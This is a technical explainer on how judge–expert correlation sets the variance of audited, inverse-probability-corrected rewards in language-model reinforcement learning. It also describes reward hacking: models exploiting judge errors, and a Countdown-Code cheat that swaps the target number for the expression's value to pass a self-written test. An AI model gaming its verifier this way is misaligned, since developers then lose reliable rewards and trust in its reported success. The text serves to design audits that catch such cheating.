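# How judge–expert agreement determines variance reduction in corrected rewards

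## The corrected reward and where its noise comes from

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by giving each output a numerical reward and making high-reward outputs more likely. A careful expert would give the best rewards, but experts are slow and expensive. A cheap scorer, such as a second language model or a few unit tests, can score every output, but it makes mistakes, and a model in training tends to exploit them. One compromise is to have the cheap scorer score every output, send a small random share to the expert, and use the expert's scores to correct the rewards. The correction makes the reward right on average but adds noise. The amount of noise depends on how well the cheap score predicts the expert's.

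The *judge* is the cheap scorer. The *expert* is the expensive scorer, whose scores the developers would train on if they could afford them for every output. An *audit* is an expert check of one output, chosen at random with a known probability.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to medical questions, and the judge scores all of them on a scale from 0 to 1. For each answer, a random number generator then decides, with probability 0.1, whether the expert scores it too. The expert scores about 100 answers, but the count varies because the draws are independent, and 85 or 115 would not be unusual. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) uses the same kind of random selection to choose which chest X-rays get an expert label, so it also meets its labeling budget only on average.

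### The formula

Write Y for the expert's score of an answer, J for the judge's score and p for the audit probability. The developers fix two more numbers in advance: a coefficient λ, which multiplies the judge's score, and a constant m, which they add to it. The sum m + λJ serves as a guess at Y before anyone has audited the answer. The part of the expert's score that the guess misses is the *residual*:

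D = Y − m − λJ

Only an audit reveals it. Let A equal 1 if the expert audits the answer and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is then

R = m + λJ + (A/p) D

At p = 0.1, roughly nine answers in ten keep the guess as their reward. The rest are audited, and each gets the guess plus ten times its residual. The residual is multiplied by ten because each audited answer also stands in for about nine others that nobody checked.

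Choosing λ and m well is the business of "The best coefficient for the judge's score", and for now any fixed values will do. With λ = 1 and m = 0 the guess is the judge's raw score. With λ = 0 the judge drops out altogether and the reward becomes

R = m + (A/p)(Y − m)

This case is *audits alone*, the baseline for deciding whether a judge is worth using. If m is also zero, the reward is Y/p for each audited answer and zero for the rest. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The constant m is worth keeping, since it takes almost no effort to include. With p = 0.1, an audited answer that the expert scores 0.7 gets a reward of 7 if m = 0, but only 1.6 if m = 0.6.

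### Why a bad judge does not bias the reward

Hold one answer fixed, so that Y and J are fixed too and only the lottery is random. A averages to p, and therefore

E[R | Y, J] = m + λJ + (p/p)(Y − m − λJ)

= Y

The guess appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Those two lines don't assume that the judge is accurate. It could favour long answers, score everyone too generously, or return random numbers, and R would still average to Y. A poor judge adds variance to R but doesn't bias it. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses an arbitrary machine-learning model in place of the judge and likewise assumes nothing about its accuracy.

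The guarantee does have conditions, and they concern the audits.

The developers must know p. Suppose they divide by 0.1, but an overworked expert returns only 8 answers in every 100, again at random. The correction is then, on average, four-fifths of the size it should be, and the reward averages to Y − 0.2D, which leaves one fifth of the guess's error in place. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) derives the general rule for a related problem, in which a website has click data only for the ads it showed. The bias is the average product of two errors, the error of the prediction and the relative error of the probability. It is zero if either error is zero, which is why the method is called doubly robust. So when p is wrong, the judge's accuracy affects the bias.

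The probability of expert review must also be positive for every output whose score may need correcting. A zero probability would make the correction divide by zero and, in practice, leave the judge's error in place. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use inverse-probability audits to estimate how a small change to a model would alter its rate of cheating. Their proof requires correct audit labels and a positive audit probability for every response the verifier accepts.

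In practice, I would worry most about that last requirement, because the formula reproduces the expert's systematic mistakes as readily as the expert's good judgment.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models with a weak check on every output and a strong check on a limited share of the outputs that pass the weak one. They compare choosing that share at random with using their own rule, which starts with the prompts where the fewest outputs pass. They assume that the strong check is reliable, and they warn that training would push the model toward any blind spots in that check.

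Finally, λ and m must not depend on the outcome of the lottery. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) proves that a related formula is unbiased if the predictions are "external", meaning they were built without using the random assignment.

### Where the formula comes from

Several fields found this correction separately. In simulation, engineers call it a control variate. They take a noisy quantity and subtract a correlated one whose average they already know. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu et al., 2026) cites a 1981 analysis of the technique. Survey statisticians have used the correction since the 1970s as the difference estimator (λ = 1) and the regression estimator (λ fitted to the sample). Statisticians who work on missing data treat the unaudited scores as missing values and call the method augmented inverse-probability weighting. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos,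 Bates et al., 2023) brought it into machine learning as PPI, which averages a model's predictions over a large dataset and corrects the average with a small set of true labels. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI equations match the older survey ones.

### One audited answer and one unaudited answer

If m = 0.1 and λ = 0.8, and the judge gives two answers the same score of 0.75, the guess for each is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70.

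The lottery skips the first answer. Its reward is 0.70, whatever the expert would have thought of it.

The second answer goes to the expert, who finds a serious error and gives it 0.40. The residual is −0.30, so the reward is 0.70 − 0.30/0.1 = −2.30. This is below the scale's minimum of 0 and 2.70 below the expert's score. Without the audit, the same answer would have received 0.70, which is 0.30 above the expert's score. That outcome is nine times as likely, so the two errors cancel on average: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × (−2.30) = 0.40.

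The jump grows with the disagreement. The second answer's reward would have been 3.70 if the expert had given it 1.00, and the audit would have changed nothing if the expert had given it 0.70. As long as the guess stays between 0 and 1, the reward at p = 0.1 can range from −9 to 10. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) proves a slightly looser general limit of 1 + M on the reward's absolute value, where M is the largest value of 1/p.

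Jumps like this occur in real training. In Countdown-Code, one of the environments Li and colleagues use, a model writes an arithmetic expression to reach a target number, along with a test of its own solution. A response that passes the test earns 1.2. The common cheat is to replace the target with the value of the expression, which the strong check catches by going back to the original problem. In one of the random designs that Li and colleagues train with for comparison, each passing response is audited with probability 0.28, and a cheat earns −0.8 on average. A cheat keeps its 1.2 if it isn't caught and drops to 1.2 − 2.0/0.28, or −5.94, if it is.

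### The variance of a single reward

The law of total variance expresses the variance of R for a randomly drawn output as the sum of two terms, the variance of R's mean from one output to another and the average variance of R within a single output.

The first part is easy, since R averages to Y for each output. It equals Var(Y).

For the second part, hold the output fixed again. Only the term (A/p)D can vary. A is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the variance of the whole term is

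(D²/p²) × p(1 − p) = ((1 − p)/p) × D²

For the second answer above that comes to 9 × 0.09 = 0.81, a standard deviation of 0.9 on a scale only one point long. Averaging over outputs and adding the first part gives

Var(R) = Var(Y) + ((1 − p)/p) × E[D²]

Zrnic and Candès reach the same expression in a more general form, which lets p differ from output to output.

Var(Y) is the spread of true quality across outputs, assuming for now that the expert always gives the same output the same score. Training is supposed to pick up these differences in quality. Neither λ nor J appears in this term, so no judge can remove it, and it would remain even if the expert checked every output. The term is absent in the survey setting that Mozer describes because survey statisticians treat the pool of items as fixed and count only the randomness of the sampling.

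The other term is audit noise, which depends on the judge through E[D²], the mean squared residual. Its multiplier depends only on the audit rate p and grows as audits become rarer, so the same errors in the guess add more noise when fewer answers are audited. The multiplier is 9 at p = 0.1, or 100 audits of the 1,000 answers. It falls to 4 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.5, and rises to 99 at p = 0.01.

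Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, so Var(Y) = 0.04. With audits alone and m set to the expert's average score, the mean squared residual is also 0.04, and the variance of the reward is 0.04 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.40. A judge that halves the mean squared residual to 0.02 reduces the variance to 0.04 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.22. Audit noise still makes up about four-fifths of that variance.

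A variance of 0.22 means a standard deviation of 0.47 for a single reward, more than twice the spread in quality that the reward is meant to detect. The average over all 1,000 answers has a standard error of only about 0.015, and most of the statistical literature deals only with that average. Training applies each reward to its own answer, so the noise in single rewards matters there. The section "Which correlation matters in a training update" explains how.

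Experts' ratings are also less consistent than assumed so far. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018), an early example of pairing a judge with human experts, combined automatic text metrics with crowdworkers' ratings of machine-written summaries and answers. It separated the spread of true quality from *expert noise*, the variation between repeated ratings of the same output. For the overall quality of summaries, both were 0.28. Expert noise enters both terms of the formula, through Var(Y) and through the residual, because the judge cannot predict it. At p = 0.1, it is therefore counted ten times in total. The variance formula of Dudík and colleagues has a separate term for this noise, and they call the part due to the prediction's error the "importance weighting penalty".

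The audit term contains the mean *square* of the residual, so a constant error adds as much variance as a varying one with the same mean square. For example, a judge might rank every answer perfectly but score each one 0.2 too high. With its raw scores (λ = 1 and m = 0), the residual is −0.2 on every answer, which adds 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 to the variance, the same audit noise as in the example without a judge. Setting m to −0.2 removes all of this noise.

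## The best coefficient for the judge's score

The best λ and m are the pair that makes the audit noise smallest. Since the audit rate only sets the multiplier, they are the same whether the expert checks one answer in a hundred or one in two. They minimise

E[D²] = E[(Y − m − λJ)²]

This is ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line to a scatter of points. Each point is an answer, with the judge's score on the horizontal axis and the expert's on the vertical. λ is the slope and m is the intercept.

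### Fitting the line

The mean square of any quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. For the residual, that gives

E[D²] = Var(Y − λJ) + (mean(Y) − m − λ × mean(J))²

The first term doesn't contain m, because adding a fixed number to a quantity leaves its variance alone. The second term is zero when

m = mean(Y) − λ × mean(J)

So for any λ, good or bad, the best constant is the one that makes the residual average to zero.

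That leaves the variance, which expands to

Var(Y − λJ) = Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, J) + λ² Var(J)

Cov(Y, J) is the covariance, the average product of the two scores' deviations from their means. As a function of λ, the right-hand side is a parabola that opens upward, provided the judge doesn't give every answer the same score. Its derivative is −2 Cov(Y, J) + 2λ Var(J), which is zero at

λ* = Cov(Y, J)/Var(J)

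and the constant that goes with it is m* = mean(Y) − λ* × mean(J).

Suppose the expert's scores for the medical answers average 0.60 and the judge's average 0.625. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 and the judge's variance is 0.04, so λ* = 0.8 and m* = 0.60 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.10. The guess of 0.70 in the earlier example used these values. They reduce E[D²] from 0.04 with audits alone to 0.0144.

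The judge's score should be shrunk even when it has the same scale and spread as the expert's, because some of the judge's spread is error. Suppose the spreads match and the correlation ρ between the two scores is 0.8. When the judge puts an answer 0.2 above its usual score, the best linear prediction is that the expert will put it only 0.16 above the expert's usual score. In general, λ* equals ρ times the expert's standard deviation divided by the judge's, so λ* equals ρ when the two standard deviations match.

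For a judge that only passes (1) or fails (0) outputs, the line goes through just two points. Its value at 0, m*, is the expert's average score among the outputs the judge fails, and its value at 1, m* + λ*, is the expert's average among those the judge passes.

### Why the judge's scale doesn't matter

Rescaling, shifting or reversing the judge's scores leaves every guess the same, because the fit adjusts λ* and m* to compensate. If the same judge scores out of 10 instead of 1, the best coefficient, λ*, falls from 0.8 to 0.08. If the judge becomes 0.2 more generous to every answer, λ* stays at 0.8 and m* drops from 0.10 to −0.06. If the judge reports 1 − J instead of J, so that a high score means a bad answer, the fit gives λ* = −0.8 and m* = 0.90.

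If the new score is a + bJ, with b not zero, then any guess of the form m + λJ can also be written as a constant plus a multiple of the new score. J and the new score therefore give the same set of possible guesses, so the best guess is the same for both.

Shifting and rescaling the judge's scores beforehand therefore doesn't help. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) prove a version of this for large samples in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. They wanted to estimate averages for tasks with very few human labels by learning from other tasks how the judge's scores relate to human ones. If the learned relationship is only a shift and a rescaling, using it is no better than fitting λ within the task.

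A nonlinear correction can help, though. Emmenegger and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces the straight line with a step function that never decreases. In their case study, GPT-5-mini estimated how much two chatbot answers to an election question differed, and people rated the same pairs. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that for averages over large samples, no other nondecreasing transformation of the judge's score gives a lower variance than the isotonic one. They also warn that the straight line can be more stable when there are few labels. A pass/fail judge doesn't need a nonlinear correction, because it gives only two scores and a straight line can fit any two points.

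### What the constant does without a judge

Now take an expert who only passes or fails outputs, and who passes 90% of them. With λ = 0 and m = 0 the residual is Y itself, so E[D²] is 0.90. With λ = 0 and m = 0.9 the residual is 0.1 for the outputs that pass and −0.9 for those that fail, and

E[D²] = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

The constant removes nine-tenths of the audit noise without a judge. At p = 0.1, the noise falls from 8.1 to 0.81.

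A judge that passes every output can't tell good from bad, yet its raw score (λ = 1 and m = 0) appears to remove eight-ninths of the noise. The residual is 0 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones, so E[D²] is 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the reward alone at m = 0. Setting m to 0.9 without the judge does slightly better. Developers who compare a judge with the reward at m = 0 will therefore credit the judge with a reduction that a constant would have achieved. This is why the audits-only baseline keeps its constant.

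Leaving out m also distorts λ, because the line must then pass through the origin. Its best slope becomes E[YJ]/E[J²] instead of Cov(Y, J)/Var(J). Ma and Candès use an estimator of this kind, with a tuned λ and no constant. For the medical answers the slope would be about 0.95, because λ now has to get the average guess roughly right as well as follow changes in the judge's score. This raises E[D²] only slightly, from 0.0144 to 0.0153. But unless the developers also fit m, the increase depends on the judge's scale. If the judge scored the same answers from 5 to 6 instead of 0 to 1, E[D²] would rise to 0.034, not far below the 0.04 from audits alone.

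Much of the statistical literature ignores the constant, and for its purposes it is right to. It deals with the average over a batch, usually with a fixed number of labels. Emmenegger and colleagues estimate the expert's average over a test set as

average of Y over the audited items + λ × (average of J over all items − average of J over the audited items)

If the judge adds 0.2 to every score, both averages of J go up by 0.2 and the difference between them stays the same. The variance formula therefore contains only variances and a covariance.

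With an independent lottery and division by p, the shift doesn't cancel. Take the 1,000 answers again, with a judge whose raw score is always exactly 0.2 too high. If the lottery picks 100 answers, the corrections lower the batch average by 0.2, as they should. If it picks 115, they lower it by 0.23, and if it picks 85, by 0.17. This noise comes from variation in the number of audits. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, also use a lottery, but they divide by the number of labels they actually collect, so a constant shift cancels exactly.

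Fixing the number of audits doesn't help a single reward, however. The errors cancel across the batch, but every answer keeps its own.

### The cost of a wrong coefficient

To see what happens when λ isn't λ*, split the residual into the best one and an error:

Y − λJ = (Y − λ*J) − (λ − λ*)J

The two parts are uncorrelated, because Cov(Y − λ*J, J) = Cov(Y, J) − λ* Var(J), and the definition of λ* makes this zero. Their variances therefore add. The first part has variance Var(Y) − Cov(Y, J)²/Var(J), which is Var(Y)(1 − ρ²). So

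Var(Y − λJ) = Var(Y)(1 − ρ²) + (λ − λ*)² Var(J)

The first term is the variance that remains with the best coefficient, which is discussed in "How the saving follows from the correlation". The second is the variance added by using a different coefficient.

Suppose both scores have variance 1 and ρ = 0.8, so that λ* = 0.8:

| λ | Variance left by the best coefficient | Cost of the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
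| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

At λ = 1.6 the variance is the same as with no judge, and beyond that using the judge increases the variance. The variance added by a wrong coefficient grows with the square of the error, so small errors add little. A coefficient 10% too high or too low raises the variance from 0.36 to about 0.366, which is less than 2%.

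The formula assumes that m is adjusted whenever λ changes. If it isn't, E[D²] also includes the square of the average residual, which can be larger than the increase from changing λ alone. For the medical answers, raising λ from 0.8 to 1 and adjusting m adds only 0.0016 to E[D²]. Leaving m at 0.10 makes the average residual −0.125, which adds another 0.0156. Together, these more than double E[D²], from 0.0144 to 0.0316, and about nine-tenths of the increase comes from not adjusting m.

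### Power tuning

The original PPI sets λ, the coefficient on the predictions, to 1, so poor predictions can give wider confidence intervals than the labels alone. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fix this by estimating the λ that minimises the variance. They call this power tuning because a lower variance gives a statistical test more power.

For an average, the estimated coefficient is the covariance of predictions and labels divided by the variance of the predictions, with a correction for sample size that is explained in the next part. The covariance is computed on the labelled items, since only those have labels, and the variance on all items, since every item has a prediction.

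In a simulated test of the method, the labels had variance 1 and the predictions were the labels plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. There were 10,000 unlabelled items and a varying number of labelled ones. With little noise, the tuned intervals were about as wide as those from λ = 1, and with a lot of noise, they were close in width to those from labels alone. With moderate noise, they were clearly narrower than both.

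The wrong-coefficient formula explains this. The slope is 1 divided by one plus the noise variance, which is 0.99, 0.5 and 0.2 in the three cases. The first slope is almost 1, so λ = 1 is nearly right, and the last is fairly close to 0, so λ = 0 is nearly right. When the slope is 0.5, λ = 0 and λ = 1 are equally wrong, and each leaves about twice the variance of the tuned value.

Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply power tuning to "autoraters", their term for automatic judges such as prompted language models. They point out that this amounts to recalibrating the judge by multiplying its scores by λ*. They define λ as a number between 0 and 1, which makes sense if λ is a degree of trust. But the best value can lie outside that range because λ also converts units.

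Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the expert's have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Then λ* is 0.6 × 0.2/0.05 = 2.4. This coefficient leaves a variance of 0.0256, while capping it at 1 would leave 0.0305. If the judge scores faults, so that its score tends to fall as the expert's rises, the best coefficient is negative, and a floor of 0 would leave the judge's scores unused. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that estimating an average requires no such limits, though some other estimates need them for computational reasons. According to van der Laan and van der Laan, the official PPI++ software limits the coefficient anyway, which can make the estimate less precise.

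To tune a reward, developers can estimate mean(J) and Var(J) from all outputs, and mean(Y) and Cov(Y, J) from audits. However, λ and m must not depend on the lottery that determines the rewards they are used in. Broska and Howes note that fitting λ to the same labels introduces a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to one over the number of labels. Developers can avoid this bias by using audits from earlier batches, or by splitting the outputs into several parts and fitting the coefficients for each part on the others (cross-fitting). Either way, λ is an estimate, and "When the judge makes the variance worse than audits alone" covers the drawbacks of using one.

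### Why two formulas circulate

Anyone who looks up the best coefficient will find two answers. Van der Laan and van der Laan give Cov(Y, J)/Var(J), and so do Emmenegger and colleagues. Angelopoulos and colleagues give

Cov(Y, J)/((1 + n/N) Var(J))

where n is the number of labelled items and N the number of unlabelled ones. Both are correct, but they belong to different estimators.

Both estimators start from the average of Y over the n labelled items and add λ times a difference between two averages of J. In the pooled version, the difference is

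average of J over all n + N items − average of J over the n labelled items

In PPI++ it is

average of J over the N unlabelled items − average of J over the n labelled items

The pooled average already contains the labelled items, so the first difference is exactly N/(n + N) times the second. A coefficient of λ in the pooled version therefore has the same effect as λ × N/(n + N) in PPI++. This fully explains the factor 1/(1 + n/N), which equals N/(n + N).

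The variance gives the same answer. If the two sets of items are separate random samples, then n times the variance of the PPI++ estimate is, as Broska and Howes write it,

Var(Y − λJ) + (n/N) λ² Var(J)

The second term arises because the judge's average over N items is an estimate, and a larger λ adds more of that estimate's error to the result. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ × (1 + n/N) × Var(J) = Cov(Y, J), which is the PPI++ formula.

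The difference depends on which items the judge's average covers. People usually explain it by whether the labelled items belong to the judged pool or form a separate sample, which is a good first guide but doesn't cover every case. Broska and Howes use a single pool and label a random subset of it, yet they still need the factor because they average the predictions over only the unlabelled items.

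The corrected reward includes the guess m + λJ for every output, audited or not, so it is the pooled kind and its coefficient is the plain slope.

Confusing the two formulas matters little when audits are rare. In an illustration by Hofer and colleagues, with 100 human ratings and 5,000 automatic ones, the factor is 1.02. With 100 audits among 1,000 answers, n/N is 100/900 and the factor is 1.11, so a developer who copied the PPI++ formula would use 0.72 instead of 0.8. In the example with unit variances, this raises the residual variance from 0.36 to 0.366. If the expert audits half the answers, the factor is 2, the coefficient drops to 0.4, and the residual variance rises to 0.52.

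The same confusion affects the original PPI. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that its fixed λ = 1 is equivalent to a pooled coefficient of 1 + n/N. With as many labelled items as unlabelled ones, that coefficient is 2, which has the same effect as doubling every prediction. So even predictions that exactly match the expert's average score for each item get too much weight.

### When some outputs are likelier to get an audit

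Developers may want to audit some outputs more often than others, for instance those the judge is unsure about. Each output then has its own p, and the reward divides by that p. The multiplier (1 − p)/p can no longer come out of the average, so the quantity to minimise becomes

E[w D²], with w = (1 − p)/p

This is weighted least squares. The solution has the same form as before, with a weighted average in place of every plain one:

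λ* = Cov_w(Y, J)/Var_w(J)

m* = mean_w(Y) − λ* × mean_w(J)

Here mean_w(Y) is E[wY]/E[w], and the weighted variance and covariance use deviations from these weighted means. If p is the same for every output, the weights cancel and the coefficient reduces to the plain slope.

The weights are largest for outputs that the expert rarely sees, because a large residual on one of those causes the biggest jump in the reward when the output is audited. An output that is certain to be audited has weight zero, because its reward is exactly Y regardless of the guess.

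Suppose half the outputs are short and half are long. The expert audits short ones with probability 0.5 and long ones with probability 0.05, so the weights are 1 and 19. The slope is 0.9 for short outputs and 0.5 for long ones, while the means and the judge's variance are the same in both groups. The plain slope is 0.7, but the best coefficient for the reward is (0.9 + 19 × 0.5)/20 = 0.52. This is close to the slope for long outputs, even though only half the outputs are long.

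Short outputs are ten times as likely to be audited, so the audited outputs are not a representative sample. To correct for this when estimating the slope, each audited output needs a weight of w/p, or (1 − p)/p². Ma and Candès use the same weights to estimate the variance of their averages from the labels they have.

However, the paper's printed formula for λ* needs a correction. With a constant p of 0.1, it gives one-ninth of the plain slope, which doesn't minimise the variance of the paper's estimator. This looks like a misprint. The formula multiplies the prediction by (1 − p)/p before taking the covariance and variance. Multiplying it by (A − p)/p instead, where A is 1 for a labelled item and 0 otherwise, turns the ratio into E[wYJ]/E[wJ²], the correct weighted slope for an estimator without a constant.

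## How the saving follows from the correlation

With the best coefficient and constant, the mean squared residual is Var(Y)(1 − ρ²). Putting this into the variance of the corrected reward gives

Var(R) = Var(Y) + ((1 − p)/p) × Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)

= (Var(Y)/p) × (1 − ρ²(1 − p))

Audits alone, with m set to the expert's average score, are the case ρ = 0, so their variance is Var(Y)/p. The judge therefore lowers the variance by the fraction

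saving = ρ²(1 − p)

For the medical answers, ρ = 0.8 and p = 0.1, so the saving is 0.64 × 0.9, or 57.6%. The variance of a reward falls from 0.40 to about 0.17, and its standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.41.

Only ρ and p appear in the saving. The judge's scale and any constant generosity drop out, because λ* and m* adjust for them.

### Why the correlation is squared

The standard deviation of the guess m* + λ*J is ρ times that of the expert's score Y, which for the medical answers is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its variance is therefore ρ² times the expert's, or 0.0256 out of 0.04. At λ* the guess and the residual are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of Y, and the residual's variance is the remaining 0.0144. The saving depends on ρ² rather than ρ because standard deviations don't add up like this (0.16 and 0.12 make 0.28, not 0.20).

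A correlation of 0.5 between judge and expert removes a quarter of the variance in the audit noise, which reduces the noise's standard deviation to 87% of its original value.

Squaring also removes the sign, so a judge with a correlation of −0.8 saves the same 57.6% as one at +0.8, because a negative λ* reverses its scores. A correlation of zero saves nothing, though the judge's scores may still be informative. If the judge's score is the length of an answer and the expert dislikes both very short and very long ones, the correlation can be zero even though length predicts quality well. Using that information requires a curve instead of a straight line.

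### What each correlation is worth

Audits alone at some higher probability would achieve the same variance as the judge does at p. Setting the two variances equal shows that the expert would have to do

1/(1 − ρ²(1 − p))

times as many audits. At p = 0.1 this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Saving in variance | Worth this many times the audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 1.3 |
| 0.71 | 45% | 1.8 |
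| 0.8 | 58% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 5.3 |

With the judge at 0.8, 100 audits of the 1,000 medical answers do the work of about 236.

Most of the gain comes at high correlations. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 is worth another 20 audits per 100, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, a quarter of that distance, is worth more than 160. This is because halving the distance to a perfect correlation nearly halves the residual variance when ρ is near 1. The residual variance drops from 19% of Var(Y) to just under 10% between 0.9 and 0.95, but only from 91% to 75% between 0.3 and 0.5. Improving a good judge can therefore help far more than improving a poor one by the same amount.

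Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the same multiplier for statistical tests, with the share of labelled items in place of p, and checks it by simulation. The simulations had 1,000 judged items and varied the number of human labels, the effect size and the shape of the judge's errors. For each setting, Arawjo calculated how many labels a test without the judge would need to detect the effect as often. At ρ² = 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63), it would need 1.57 times as many labels on average. At ρ² = 0.6, the multiplier was about 2.3. At ρ² = 0.2 (a correlation of 0.45), it was only 1.06 in the worst setting.

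From these results, Arawjo recommends as a rule of thumb a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using one below 0.2. The formula has no such threshold, since any nonzero correlation lowers the variance if λ is right. The threshold is a judgement about whether a gain of a few percent is worth the effort of running a judge and estimating λ. If the judge is already running for another reason, a lower threshold seems defensible.

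The simulations showed that Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, is the relevant one for tests that use only the order of the scores, such as the Wilcoxon test. A corrected reward uses the scores themselves, so the relevant correlation here is the ordinary (Pearson) one.

### The judged pool is finite

Even a perfect judge reduces the variance by only the fraction 1 − p. If ρ = 1, every residual is zero, but the variance of true quality, Var(Y), remains, while audits alone give a variance of Var(Y)/p. At p = 0.1 the largest possible reduction is 90%, the same reduction as having the expert score every answer, which would take ten times as many audits.

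The cap matters more when audits are common. Using a judge with ρ = 0.8 reduces variance as much as collecting 2.7 times as many audits when p = 0.01, 2.4 times as many when p = 0.1, and 1.5 times as many when p = 0.5.

The cap disappears when the judged items are themselves the thing to measure, as in survey statistics, because Var(Y) then drops out of the total. Emmenegger and colleagues treat a benchmark this way, and their variance for an average over N items with n labels is

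(1/n)(1 − n/N) × Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)

Here the judge removes the full fraction ρ². It also removes that fraction of the audit noise in a corrected reward, which falls by 64% for the medical answers whatever the audit rate. The 58% figure for the same judge is the fall in a total that also includes the spread of true quality. Training is supposed to respond to that spread, so the fall in audit noise is arguably the more informative number.

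Developers can also use the judge to cut the number of audits instead of the variance. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out this version for studies in which experts review only some of the outputs. The starting point is n*, the number of expert ratings the study would need without a judge. With N judged items, the number of expert ratings falls to

n = N(1 − ρ²)/(N/n* − ρ²)

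This is Kim's variance condition solved for n, where the variance is that of the corrected reward divided by N. For the medical answers, n* = 100 and N = 1,000, so 38 audits with the judge give the same variance as 100 without it.

Kim's example has a target of 200 ratings and ρ² = 0.7. Judging 2,000 items reduces the number of expert ratings required to 65, and judging only 400 would still keep it under 100. As the judged pool grows, the requirement approaches n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, so judging more than 2,000 items would save at most about five more ratings. A larger pool saves few ratings when the judge is weak. With a target of 100 ratings and ρ² = 0.1, going from 200 judged items to 400 lowers the requirement from 95 to 92, whereas at ρ² = 0.8 it falls from 33 to 25.

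These numbers depend on ρ², which the developers have to guess or estimate from a pilot. Kim warns that if the pilot overestimates ρ², the study will have too few expert ratings, and recommends planning with a deliberately low value. Small pilots tend to overestimate ρ². For example, if a judge's scores are pure noise, the squared correlation in a pilot with 30 labels still averages about 3%.

### Expert noise

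The calculation so far treats the expert's score of an answer as a fixed number. But expert scores contain noise that no judge can predict, which limits the correlation that even a perfect judge can reach.

Let Q be the average of very many expert scores of one answer, its true quality in the sense used earlier. Let γ be the variance of the expert noise divided by the variance of Q, and let r be the correlation between the judge's score and Q. Noise makes the expert's scores more variable, Var(Y) = (1 + γ) Var(Q), but it doesn't change their covariance with J. So

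ρ² = r²/(1 + γ)

A perfect judge has r = 1, and its correlation with the scores that the expert actually gives is still only 1/√(1 + γ).

Chaganty and colleagues state the result as *data efficiency*, the number of human judgments needed without the automatic score divided by the number needed with it:

(1 + γ)/(1 − r² + γ)

They write ρ instead of r. Substituting for r² turns their formula into 1/(1 − ρ²). This is the same multiplier as before, but without the cap for a finite pool, because they assume the average automatic score is known.

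The last two columns of this table follow from the values of γ in their crowdworkers' ratings:

| What people assessed | γ | Highest possible ρ | Labels still needed with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of a summary | 1.23 | 0.67 | 55% |
| Redundancy of a summary | 0.61 | 0.79 | 38% |
| Overall quality of a summary | 1.00 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Editing that a summary needs | 0.36 | 0.86 | 26% |
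| Answer correct according to any source passage | 0.95 | 0.72 | 49% |
| Average correctness over the source passages | 0.91 | 0.72 | 48% |

At γ = 0.95, then, a perfect judge only about halves the number of labels needed. It reduces the variance of a corrected reward at p = 0.1 by 46%, about as much as the judge with a correlation of 0.71 in the earlier table.

Even with a perfect judge, the corrected reward has some noise, because developers don't know that the judge is perfect and so still audit it. Each audit adds the noise of one expert's rating to the reward, multiplied by ten at p = 0.1. If developers knew that the judge was perfect, they would stop auditing and train on its scores.

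*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking chatbots by human votes. With a perfect judge, the share of comparisons that people see could shrink toward zero. But human preferences are noisy, so even a highly accurate judge can't reproduce individual votes, and people have to keep voting.

Votes can be so noisy that even a perfect judge has a low ρ². Suppose that in half of all comparisons 70% of people prefer chatbot A's answer, and in the other half 30% do. A perfect judge would report 0.7 and 0.3. The variance of those two numbers is 0.04, while the variance of single votes is 0.25, so ρ² can't exceed 0.16. If people split 90 to 10 instead, the limit rises to 0.64. So a saving of 15% could come from a poor judge of lopsided comparisons or an excellent judge of close ones.

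Emmenegger and colleagues collected several expert ratings per item and treated their average as the truth. Averaging raises ρ, but every extra rating uses up part of the budget. Suppose γ = 1, r = 0.8, and the budget is 100 expert ratings for 1,000 answers. Rating 100 answers once each gives rewards with a variance of 14.2 times Var(Q), while rating 50 answers twice each gives 17.8 times Var(Q). The total noise from the ratings is the same in both plans, but with 50 audits each residual has to be multiplied by twenty instead of ten. Under these assumptions, which ignore any fixed cost per answer, rating more answers once each is always at least as good as rating fewer answers several times.

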